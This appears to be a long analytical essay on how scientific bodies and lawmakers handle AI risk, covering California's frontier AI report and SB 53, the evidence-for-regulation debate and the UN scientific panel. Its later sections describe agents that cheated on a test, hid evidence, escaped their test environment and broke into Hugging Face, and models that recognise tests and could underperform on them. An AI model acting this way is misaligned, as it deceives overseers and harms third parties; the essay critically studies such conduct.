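Some later evidence favours Cohen and his colleagues. By 2026, Bengio's team was reporting that models were increasingly able to tell when someone was testing them. The proposal is weakest in defining which systems to ban. Today's agents learn partly by imitating human text and partly through reinforcement learning, and they can already plan over hours of work. A regulator would have to decide when such a system counts as a long-term planner and when it is capable enough to ban. Narayanan and Kapoor would also object that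 the ban restricts people's freedom because of a danger that nobody has yet observed in full.

### Editorial positions

In 2023, *Nature* called for more attention to AI's present harms and described warnings of extreme risk as fearmongering. Price and Connelly thought this was irresponsible, because leading scientists were among those giving the warnings and the editors had not gathered comparable expertise on the other side. Their best point is that *Nature* could not know the warnings were wrong, though they did not claim the warnings were right. The editors could have made their case about present harms without dismissing the warnings.

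By December 2025 the journal's emphasis had changed, and its editors were calling for international cooperation on AI safety. They do not seem to have withdrawn the earlier editorial, and the two are compatible, since someone can want strict safety rules and still dislike talk of extinction. A month later *Nature* published Betley's experiment, which researchers who fear loss of control often cite, but a journal chooses studies for their quality and interest, and publishing one does not mean endorsing a forecast.

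*Science* does not appear to have taken an editorial position on extreme risk. Lazar and Nelson signed their editorial as outside contributors, so it represents their own views, just as the Policy Forum articles represent those of Bengio and his co-authors. The journal published both sides, though it gave considerably more space to those warning of extreme risk. Supporters who cite "a paper in *Science*" as proof that scientists have accepted the danger are therefore overstating what publication there shows.

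## California's expert report on frontier AI, and the dispute over evidence

The path from academic report to law is much easier to trace in California than it is for the International AI Safety Report or the *Science* papers, which are hard to connect to any law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, in September 2024 and asked three senior scholars to advise the state on what to do instead. They published their final report in June 2025. That September Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that follows several of the report's recommendations.

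### The veto of SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 for models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), the bill would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training, install a way to shut a model down, assess its risks and submit to outside audits. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and created a state board to oversee them. Bengio and his co-authors had called for several of the same measures in *Science* in May 2024.

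In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model. He also refused to settle for a law "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. Wiener replied in a statement that leading AI experts had helped write the bill, and he rejected any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis.

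Newsom announced the expert work on the day of the veto and introduced its best-known leader, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, as the "godmother of AI", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li had publicly opposed the vetoed bill, SB 1047, as a threat to American innovation, and her AI start-up had raised $230 million, as Fortune (2024) reported. By contrast, the chair Britain had chosen was already on record as fearing extinction from AI. Li's co-leads were Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

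### A small group of authors and a wider group of reviewers

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) lists 23 contributors, all from the co-leads' three institutions, including 14 from Stanford. Dawn Song, who had signed the *Science* paper on extreme risks, was a senior adviser. Deborah Raji, who audits the harms of existing AI systems, helped write the report.

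The draft's 24 reviewers came from more places and held more varied opinions. They included Bengio and Gillian Hadfield from the *Science* paper, and Arvind Narayanan, who doubts that anyone can put a useful number on extinction risk. The reviewers didn't necessarily agree with the draft, but they had a chance to point out errors.

In December 2024 the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024) promised a draft, a period for comments and a final version by summer 2025. The draft came out on 18 March 2025 and drew more than 60 submissions. Universities, businesses and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of them. The final report, dated 17 June, summarises the criticisms but doesn't identify who made them or explain why the group rejected particular points. Readers of an IPCC report can find out both.

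Some respondents published their comments themselves. *LawAI’s Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025), for example, discussed liability and insurance. The final report mentions insurance only in passing.

### Arguing from tobacco, oil and the internet

Newsom had wanted an empirical analysis of where AI was heading, and for this the working group relied mostly on the International AI Safety Report and documents from AI companies. Its own contribution was to argue for a broader idea of evidence. Policymakers in medicine can often wait for randomised trials, but AI lacks medicine's scientific foundations, so the group also accepted historical comparisons, simulations and theoretical reasoning. It pointed out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause great harm.

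Most of the report's argument is based on three historical cases, including tobacco. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. In 1966, regulators required only a single line of warning on cigarette packs. Much of what the companies knew became public only through lawsuits, which led in 1998 to a settlement that cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the next 25 years.

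The oil industry followed a similar pattern. A 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps, and ExxonMobil's researchers later predicted global warming fairly accurately. The company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from both cases that governments need companies to disclose what they know and independent experts to check it.

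The internet case is about timing. Researchers were already writing about weak computer security in 1976. In 1988 a student released a program meant to count the machines on the internet and lost control of it, and it infected 5 to 10% of them within a day. The weaknesses remained as the internet became commercial, because by then they were very hard to remove. The authors infer that early design choices, including legal ones, can last for decades.

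These are good arguments for disclosure and outside checks, but much weaker evidence about extreme risk. The danger proved real in all three cases, and the report includes no technology that experts feared but that turned out to be safe, so the cases can't show how often early warnings are right. Tobacco and oil companies also hid what they had found, whereas an AI company doesn't know the chance of losing control of a system it hasn't built, and so can't disclose it.

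Some respondents objected that AI companies were more open than tobacco companies had ever been. The authors accept that the companies' motives may differ and say it is too early to know whether AI companies will keep their public promises.

### How the report treats extreme risk

The working group divides risks by the state of the evidence. There is clear evidence for scams, biased decisions and privacy violations. For AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, there is "unclear but growing evidence", and experts' forecasts range from a few months to several decades. The group gives no probabilities. It refers to "potentially irreversible harms" and says it doesn't know whether the people who warn of the most extreme risks are right, but that the consequences of inaction would be extremely serious if they are.

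They also advise policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what older technologies such as search engines already pose. The first International AI Safety Report had described this test for open-weight models. The test is less useful for loss of control, because search engines pose no comparable risk.

In the biggest change from the draft, the authors added several paragraphs of new findings to the final report and wrote that evidence on biological and similar weapons and on loss of control had grown even since March. In April, OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that they were needed.

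Two of the other findings in this passage date from late February, before the draft appeared, so they aren't evidence that anything changed after March. Most of the new material also comes from the companies' own reports. That may be unavoidable, but the tobacco and oil cases are warnings against relying on industry for information about its own risks.

Other revisions made the advice more specific. The authors added a discussion of the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel companies to speak, and paid more attention to AI systems that companies use only internally. They strengthened their criticism of rules triggered by computing power alone, and advised the state to start with a narrow definition of reportable incidents so that trivial reports would not distract from serious ones.

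### What SB 53 enacted and what it left out

The report neither supports nor opposes any bill, but its advice is detailed enough to compare with the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025):

| Subject | What the working group favoured | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Developers disclose risks, safeguards and the reasoning behind safety decisions | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
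| Tests before release | Developers disclose results and how independent any outside testers were | Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders took part |
| Outside testing | Legal protection for independent researchers who test models | No such protection, and no duty to use outside testers |
| Whistleblowers | Consider covering contractors, and dangers that break no law | Covers dangers that break no law, but only for employees who deal with serious safety incidents |
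| Incidents | Compulsory reports from developers, voluntary ones from users | Developers must report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may report |
| Who must comply | Don't rely on computing power alone or on general measures of company size | Developers using over 10^26 operations to train a model; heavier duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Data and use | Developers disclose data sources; someone tracks how people use models | Nothing on data sources or actual use |

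Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks the safety promises in its own published framework. This gives some legal force to if-then commitments, which the *Science* paper had urged companies to make until laws were ready. However, the company writes the framework itself, and can change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A $1 million penalty is also no more than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Smaller developers that pass the computing threshold must report incidents too, but SB 53 sets no penalty if they don't.

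The most important omission from SB 53 is outside testing. The working group summed up its approach as "trust but verify" and used tobacco and oil as examples of why verification must be independent. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, citing the working group, added compulsory annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed them before the final vote. The report names whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key ways to increase transparency. The Legislature copied this sentence almost word for word into the findings at the start of SB 53, but left out third-party evaluations.

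The whistleblower protection is also narrower than a reader of the report might expect. An engineer who notices a danger but whose job does not involve safety incidents has to rely on older, more general laws. An earlier version of the bill had covered contractors.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. That threshold is far below mass death or extinction, though one of the listed causes is a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, which is similar to the working group's marginal-risk test.

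The definition of a reportable incident is even narrower. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. If an AI agent escaped its developer and broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the developer would usually have to report it only if the agent had deceived the developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The working group had recommended starting with a narrow definition, but this one could exclude the near misses regulators learn the most from.

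Newsom objected in 2024 that SB 1047 covered only the biggest models, but in 2025 he accepted a similar limit in SB 53, probably because its duties are much lighter. SB 53 has no state board, compulsory shutdown mechanism or ban on releasing dangerous models. The Legislature concedes that smaller companies' models may become catastrophically dangerous. State officials must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, but only legislators can make them.

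### Who credited the report

In its findings, the Legislature said that the working group "recommended sound principles for policy" and that its report reflects advances in AI that could pose catastrophic risks. Wiener's office said SB 53 drew on the report's recommendations, and the bill's sponsors called the report its foundation. The Office of the Governor of California wrote in a press release, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), that the law builds on the report. The three co-leads added that the law "moves us towards" their principles, cautious wording that fits the law's omission of audits.

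The timing supports these statements. The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025, before the final report. Amendments in the Assembly later added the duties to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

But SB 53 had other sources too. Wiener had already proposed safety protocols and a public computing cluster in SB 1047, and the big AI companies were publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The report's main contribution may have been political. Newsom could hardly dismiss a bill as unscientific when it followed the advice of experts he had picked, one of whom had opposed SB 1047.

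Politicians also made the report sound a little more certain than it was. Wiener's office wrote that it "emphasized the growing evidence" for severe harms such as loss of control, but the report called that evidence unclear as well as growing. The sponsors quoted the report correctly.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected that SB 53 would make companies prepare for hypothetical dangers instead of demonstrable ones, and it called evasion of human control a highly abstract risk. Some of its objections were to earlier wording, such as a threshold based on the cost of computing, but the complaint about hypothetical dangers also applies to the final law.

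### How much evidence should come before regulation

Academics had made similar complaints. In September 2024, the month of the veto, 17 researchers, including Li, Song and Narayanan, published an open call for legislators to base AI laws on science. *A Path for Science‑ and Evidence‑based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) noted that experts disagree about which risks matter most, when they might arrive and who should deal with them. In the text posted by Stanford RegLab, the researchers warn that significant legislation may do more harm than good if legislators don't clearly understand the risks it is meant to address.

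The Institute for Advanced Study's *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) lists five priorities for governments to begin with: understand the risks better, make AI development more transparent, monitor harms after release, develop defences, and reduce divisions among AI researchers.

The case for caution is serious because a law can fix a bad measure in place. For example, legislators have identified dangerous models by the computing power used to train them, but developers now get some of their gains by letting a model compute for longer when it answers, which a training threshold doesn't count. Developers can also train a cheap model on the output of an expensive one. A rule that seemed sensible in 2023 could therefore miss dangerous systems a few years later while still burdening harmless ones.

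Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in February 2025 with *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. The paper responds to academics and also to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, citing its essay "Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst". They agree that evidence is indispensable to policy, but object to demanding too much of it before governments may act, because this leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. Harms that are new or difficult to measure will always have less evidence behind them than familiar ones, even when they are just as serious.

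Casper and his co-authors add that developers control much of the evidence and can choose what to release. They see a risk that calls for more research will be used to delay AI regulation, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies used them to delay regulation for years. They conclude that regulation should first aim to produce evidence, and set out 15 goals for doing so, such as independent risk assessments and incident reporting.

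The historical comparison is a fair warning about industry, but it doesn't show that the academics who signed the call were stalling. The stronger argument is that a strict demand for evidence can be circular. If a government needs good evidence of danger before it can compel disclosure, and the companies hold most of that evidence, it may never be able to act. This problem is related to the evidence dilemma, which comes from the speed of AI progress, but it would remain even if progress were slow.

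The commentary site Transformer was more suspicious of the motives behind calls for evidence-based policy. It noted that many of the people making them were critics of SB 1047 who doubted that AI would ever pose catastrophic risks. The slogan implied that governments should not act on those risks until researchers knew more.

The two sides had moved closer by the summer of 2025, when Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) published *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* in the Policy Forum of *Science*. The authors were the 17 signatories of the call plus Chayes, Cuéllar and Scott Singer, the other lead writer of the California report. They state that policy must help to generate evidence as well as use it. They also treat expert disagreement about risks as a reason for governments to gather evidence faster, whereas some opponents of SB 1047 had treated it as a reason to wait.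 This is very close to what Casper and his co-authors had proposed.

The remaining disagreement is over what to do if the evidence stays inconclusive. Both sides can accept reporting rules and whistleblower protections, which impose a fairly small burden and add to what everyone knows. Licences and powers to halt development are more contentious, because a government would have to use them before anyone could prove that a system was dangerous. The signatories of the 2024 call had warned against that kind of law. SB 53 avoids this dispute because it consists almost entirely of measures that produce information.

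The *Science* authors also want governments to help form a scientific consensus, despite what Stanford HAI calls "striking divides" among AI researchers. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) would give a leading role to one of the field's main conferences, and cites both the *Science* article and the reply by Casper and his co-authors. A consensus body would be useful if it recorded disagreements as carefully as agreements. But a government that needs a consensus to legislate puts pressure on scientists to produce one, and experts sometimes agree for reasons unrelated to the truth, as Miller's geneticists did in 1956.

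### Dawn Song and the idea of two camps

Song signed the 2024 *Science* paper on extreme risks, the call for evidence four months later and the 2025 article, and she advised the California working group. The lists of signatories therefore don't fit well with how people sometimes describe the dispute, as one between scientists who fear extreme risks and scientists who want evidence. Someone can consistently want governments to prepare emergency powers for exceptionally capable future systems and think that legislators understand present systems too poorly to regulate them heavily.

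But one person is weak evidence that the camps don't exist. Song is the only one of the extreme-risk paper's 25 authors who signed either call for evidence. David Krueger, another of the 25, co-wrote the reply. His co-author Dylan Hadfield-Menell helped to create the "off-switch game", which the extreme-risk paper cites. So scientists who already worried about extreme risks were more likely to object to a high standard of evidence.

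The two groups had more contact than the signatures on their own papers suggest. Seven of the 17 people who signed the 2024 call, including Bommasani, Narayanan and Song, contributed to the first full International AI Safety Report, as did Stephen Casper. They worked on the same description of the evidence while disagreeing about what governments should do with it.

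## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a standing body that assesses AI. The panel has a mandate from an assembly of 193 countries and must report every year, whereas the California working group advised one state and the International AI Safety Report depends on the continued support of the governments behind it. In 2026 the panel published a preliminary report and a brief on how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel and chairs the safety report, so the two assessments are less independent of each other than they look. He also campaigns for strict rules on frontier AI.

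### A resolution by consensus and a contested vote

Governments had committed to such a panel in the Global Digital Compact of 2024. The resolution of August 2025 also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments where the panel presents its findings. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus on the text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Iraq's delegate spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries. He said the bloc had been flexible in the negotiations but still expected help building its members' AI capacity.

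Despite the consensus, countries disagreed about how much influence governments should have over the panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, describes the disagreement in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His side wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to protect the panel from technology companies and to limit UN staff to administrative and logistical support. They couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague text that doesn't explain how the panel should set its own rules. The IPCC's rules are set by an assembly of all member governments.

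More than 2,600 people from 140 countries were candidates for the panel, according to Enterprise DNA's *UN Science Panel*. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly approved his list in February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour (about 61% of member states) and 2 against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states didn't vote.

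The American delegate had asked for the vote. She called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition this century. The United States had not forced a vote on the founding resolution six months earlier, although it did force one on another text at that meeting. It objected to the panel "as currently constituted", which could mean that it disliked the membership or the whole idea.

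The panel has no power over companies or governments, so the charge of regulating doesn't fit it very well. Its mandate is to produce reports that are relevant to policy without prescribing any. But the American worry about overreach has some basis, because the panel's first report called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. Following this mild recommendation would give the UN a larger role.

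Supporters of the panel mostly talked about who gets a say in the rules for AI. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, wanted developing countries to help shape them. Spain's delegate argued that no state can build them alone. Their case has some force. According to a UN trade agency that the panel cites, 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI.

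This is an argument for the panel's political legitimacy, however, and gives little indication of whether its science will be good. Britain's delegate came closest to addressing scientific quality when he urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish the procedures. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the Russian nominee, who it said had a role in managing a state-owned bank.

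### Could one body do both jobs?

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace had taken up this question in August 2024, when the UN panel was still only a proposal. The experts behind its paper saw a trade-off. The UN can involve every country, but it tends to be slow and political. A smaller group led by scientists can work faster and in more depth, but has less standing with governments that took no part. They favoured a broad UN assessment alongside a separate scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, and governments have ended up with roughly that arrangement:

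| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | The British government, after the Bletchley Park summit | The UN General Assembly |
| Leadership | Britain chose Bengio | The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa |
| Authors | Writers chosen by the chair, 33 of them in 2026 | 40 members, recommended by the Secretary-General and appointed by the Assembly for three years |
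| Role of governments | Nominate advisers who comment on drafts | Appoint the members, but don't approve findings |
| Subject | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military |
| Recording dissent | The 2024 rules let an adviser print an objection | The first report describes no procedure |

Like the safety report, the panel resembles the IPCC less than its supporters sometimes imply. Governments don't approve its text line by line, and it must report every year, while Oweke puts the IPCC's cycle at six to seven years.

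The biggest improvement on the safety report is who selects the authors. Neither Bengio nor the British government picked the panel's members, who serve in a personal capacity. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists members from 37 countries. The United States, China and Germany have two each, and eight members come from African countries. Members are listed by nationality rather than workplace, so Adji Bousso Dieng, a professor at Princeton, appears under Senegal. Even so, people from Africa and Latin America are authors here, while in the first safety report they mostly commented on other people's drafts.

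Of the 25 people who wrote the *Science* paper on extreme risks, only Bengio sits on the panel. Many of the other members are known for work on different subjects, such as children's use of the internet or AI for African languages. If the panel agrees that loss of control is a serious problem, that is better evidence than another statement by people who organised around that concern. The sceptics Yann LeCun, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are not members either, so the panel has few well-known people from either side of the dispute over extinction.

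The attempt to keep the panel independent has only partly succeeded. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company. He also writes that member states didn't want to entrust the secretariat to the UN's technology office, but that office now coordinates it. Nine staff from UN agencies served as rapporteurs for the first report. Three people from the United Nations University helped with drafting and editing, though they answered to the panel on content.

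### The preliminary report of July 2026

The members wrote their first report in about three months. They had one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, and published the result on 1 July. It covers seven domains:

- the science of AI and where it is heading;
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture;
- the economy;
- security, technical systems and the environment;
- human rights, information and democracy;
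- culture, personal autonomy and child safety;
- governance and reliability.

The report therefore covers extreme risk only briefly, and covers sexual deepfakes, chatbots that flatter suicidal teenagers and languages that AI handles badly in more detail. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

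#### What the panel says about catastrophe

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It describes two ways this could happen. Private individuals with little expertise could use AI maliciously, for example in hacking or biotechnology. People could also fail to keep control of highly autonomous systems, because nobody has reliable methods for doing so. The panel adds that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions, and that cases in which they don't are accumulating.

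At the launch, Bengio similarly said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, as quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). That is surely correct, but it tells policymakers little about the size of the risk, because it would be true whether the chance of catastrophe were one in ten or one in a million. Nobody can guarantee that a new aircraft will never crash either, so regulators ask its maker to show that the chance is low enough. The panel doesn't estimate the chance of a catastrophe from AI or mention human extinction.

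The panel's best argument about control is that a model able to recognise tests and mislead people could deliberately do badly on a test for dangerous abilities, so a low score would not show that the model is safe. AI companies also design most of the safety tests for their own products, and government experts mainly see the results that the companies choose to share.

Other statements about control have weaker support. The panel gives no reference for its claim that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as systems act more independently. It cites a 2015 paper for its claim that methods of keeping control remain underdeveloped, but that paper was published years before anyone had built the agents that worry the panel. Both claims may well be true, but a scientific assessment should let readers check them.

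The panel calls the evidence dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and describes several ways to get better evidence sooner. Evaluators can test agents in realistic settings instead of giving them quizzes. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings for signs of dishonesty, though outsiders need much deeper access to do this with closed models. Developers can also continue to monitor systems after release, when users do things that testers didn't think of.

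#### How it marks disagreement

The panel's mandate requires it to document both consensus and disagreement among scientists. According to a disclaimer, the report reflects a broad consensus of the panel's members, none of whom has to endorse every point. The members also affirm "their broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" should presumably be "unanimous". The report doesn't use a fixed scale of confidence or name any dissenters.

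The panel nevertheless shows clearly how far experts disagree about AI's economic effects. It reports that employment among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect. It cites forecasts that AI will add under 1% to total factor productivity over ten years, and a scenario of full automation in which output grows tenfold while wages collapse. The panel explains that much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how quickly businesses adopt AI.

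The UN panel's treatment of loss of control is much less informative. The safety report at least told ministers that some experts find it implausible and others think it likely. The UN panel describes a growing danger without solutions, and doesn't mention the researchers who think the danger is remote. It also lists seven areas in which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including biological and chemical misuse but not loss of control. The panel describes these as examples, so the omission may mean nothing. But an official who read only this document wouldn't learn how divided researchers are about one of the gravest risks it covers.

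#### Haste and publicity

Some errors suggest that three months was too short. In the summary, the panel writes that automated chemistry laboratories have increased the speed of materials discovery more than tenfold. In the main text, the same figure refers to the amount of data they process, a much smaller achievement. The summary also states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, while the figure in the main text is roughly 60%, in the United States, compared with 1940. The panel reports a 1,000% rise in the security flaws that Mozilla fixed each month in its Firefox browser, but by its own figures the number rose from 20 to 30 a month to 423, an increase of at least 1,300%. None of these errors affects the argument about catastrophic harm. Outside reviewers would probably have caught them, but the panel says that wider consultation with external experts is still to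 come.

The panel is independent of the companies and governments it writes about, but its report summarised existing research without verifying it. Praise from Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN technology envoy whose office coordinates the secretariat, therefore looks premature. He said the realities in the report were now "independently verified", according to the United Nations.

Guterres spoke more bluntly than the panel could, telling governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). Ressa, the other co-chair and a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, also went further than the text. She said the forces driving AI forward were not the ones that would deliver its benefits.

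The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, the organisers intended the report to give delegates a common scientific starting point. Delegates had five days to read it, hardly enough time for a government to have its own experts check the claims.

Part of the report's appeal to developing countries has nothing to do with extreme risk, so a warm reception from them would not show that they share Bengio's fears. China's delegate had asked in February for capacity-building to be a core issue, and the panel devotes a section to countries' unequal ability to influence how companies develop AI. It notes that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI computing clusters and China has 15%.

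The panel promised to take the dialogue's outcomes into account and said it "stands ready to take on new tasks" from member states. Each member has also pledged not to accept instructions from any government. These promises are compatible if governments only suggest topics, but the panel hasn't described how it would deal with a government that tried to influence its conclusions.

### The brief on the Hugging Face incident

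The General Assembly also allowed the panel to publish thematic briefs between annual reports. The first came out on 21 September, as heads of government gathered in New York. It is about the attack on Hugging Face, which began while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills with their safeguards deliberately reduced.

In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release about the brief, Bengio applies three conditions that researchers had long linked to loss of control, and says the attack met all of them:

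- **A misaligned goal.** The agents tried to cheat on the test and to hide the evidence.
- **The capability to pursue it.** They were skilled enough to escape from the test environment and enter another company's systems.
- **An environment that allows it.** OpenAI's defences had gaps, and nobody stopped the agents in time.

#### Incompetence and misalignment

The brief distinguishes two ways an AI system can fail, in a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. A system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands the request, and developers can often reduce such errors by making it more competent. A misaligned system takes many coordinated actions toward a goal its user doesn't want. Better planning can make this problem worse, because the system will pursue that goal more effectively.

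The panel considers the incident a documented case of misalignment. The agents left the test environment as an intermediate step that helped them cheat. A long series of random mistakes would be very unlikely to produce such a coherent plan, which is a convincing reason not to dismiss the attack as a malfunction.

The panel's more serious conclusion is that current training methods can lead agents to "adopt goals of their own". But OpenAI had given the agents a test, and they may have cheated to get a good score, which would mean they were pursuing something close to their assigned goal in a way nobody wanted. Bengio and his co-authors had described this problem of flawed reward signals in *Science*. It is dangerous, as Hugging Face's experience showed, but the incident is much weaker evidence that agents can develop a lasting purpose unrelated to their task.

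#### Defences that fail together

According to the brief, the incident exposed simultaneous failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. The panel concludes that developers need to combine several layers of safeguards. The usual calculation behind this standard advice assumes that the layers fail independently. If four defences each have a 10% chance of failing and the failures are unrelated, the chance that all four fail is one in 10,000 (0.1^4). But if one cause can defeat all of them, such as a careless company or an agent that searches for weak points, the chance could be close to 10%.

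The panel seems aware of this. It says that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, and asks whether any safeguards designed today will work once agents can understand and plan around them. It suggests building on incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered defences from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, but warns that these may not be enough.

#### What the panel infers and what it doesn't predict

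The panel infers that stopping this attack does not guarantee that people can reliably control today's agents, let alone more capable ones. It also thinks a local failure could spread across borders, which would make AI safety a matter of collective security as well as of how companies manage themselves.

It neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable. I think this is the right way to use a single incident. One case can prove that something is possible, but to estimate how often it happens, researchers would need to know how many similar tests companies have run and how many ended in an escape or an attempted one.

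LeCun, by contrast, blames the recent incidents on engineering failures, not existential risk, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists*. The panel partly agrees, calling neglected cybersecurity the "default interpretation", but they disagree over whether better engineering would be enough. LeCun's view will look stronger if companies tighten their defences and agents stop getting out, and the panel's will if agents keep finding ways around much better defences. Even if the defences hold, companies would still have to decide whether to sell systems that are prone to cheating.

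The brief deserves somewhat less trust than a full assessment. The panel released it as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Some coverage also misstated it. The panel wrote that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", but the UN's own news service reported that "current firewalls" were unravelling, in Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The panel's point was much broader than firewalls, which are a specific security technology.

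### One scientist in four roles

Two days after the brief came out, Bengio addressed the UN Security Council and made recommendations that neither the safety report nor the panel could have made. He said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that companies should have to prove to independent experts that an AI system is safe to train and safe to deploy. He also said that frontier AI should need a licence, as medicine and nuclear energy do, and that developers should have to carry liability insurance.

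He also has a stake in one of the possible solutions. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, including systems that explain and predict without pursuing goals of their own. The panel he co-chairs has now said that the usual way of training agents can produce dangerous goals. If governments accept this, they will have more reason to fund research like LawZero's. LawZero has no shareholders, and Bengio surely founded it because he already believed in the danger. But he would find it harder than most people to conclude that ordinary agents are fairly safe.

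The separation between his roles depends mostly on formal rules. The safety report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent his views, and panel members serve in a personal capacity. He mentioned neither the panel nor the report in the Security Council speech. He also has a personal standard that researchers should avoid any statement that might turn out to be wrong, especially if governments could act on it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*. He added that anyone can be biased.

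His wording does change somewhat with his role. The brief declined to predict a severe loss of control. In the speech he called the dangers "real and imminent", though he also said the future was uncertain and debated. An advocate is entitled to speak more strongly than an assessment panel, but listeners don't keep the roles separate. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an otherwise critical article about the Security Council meeting, identifies him as both the panel's co-chair and a leading advocate of AI safety. Many diplomats will have taken his demand for licences as advice from the UN's scientists.

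The former OECD chief of staff who wrote that article objects more to who was missing. Apart from the delegates, the only speakers were technology executives and Bengio, and none of them were women or came from civil society or the global South. Inviting Ressa would have helped. The writer also objects that the meeting ignored AI's effects on workers and inequality, which the writer thinks can be just as serious as losing control of agents. Some narrowing was inevitable because the Council deals with peace and security, but the panel had reported on seven domains, and Bengio, the co-chair who spoke, is best known for his work on one of the dangers.

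Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, made a more serious allegation, that the panel as a whole had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies whose systems it assesses. He reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". The alleged ties could push researchers towards alarm rather than leniency, because some early funders backed these companies out of fear of what AI might do.

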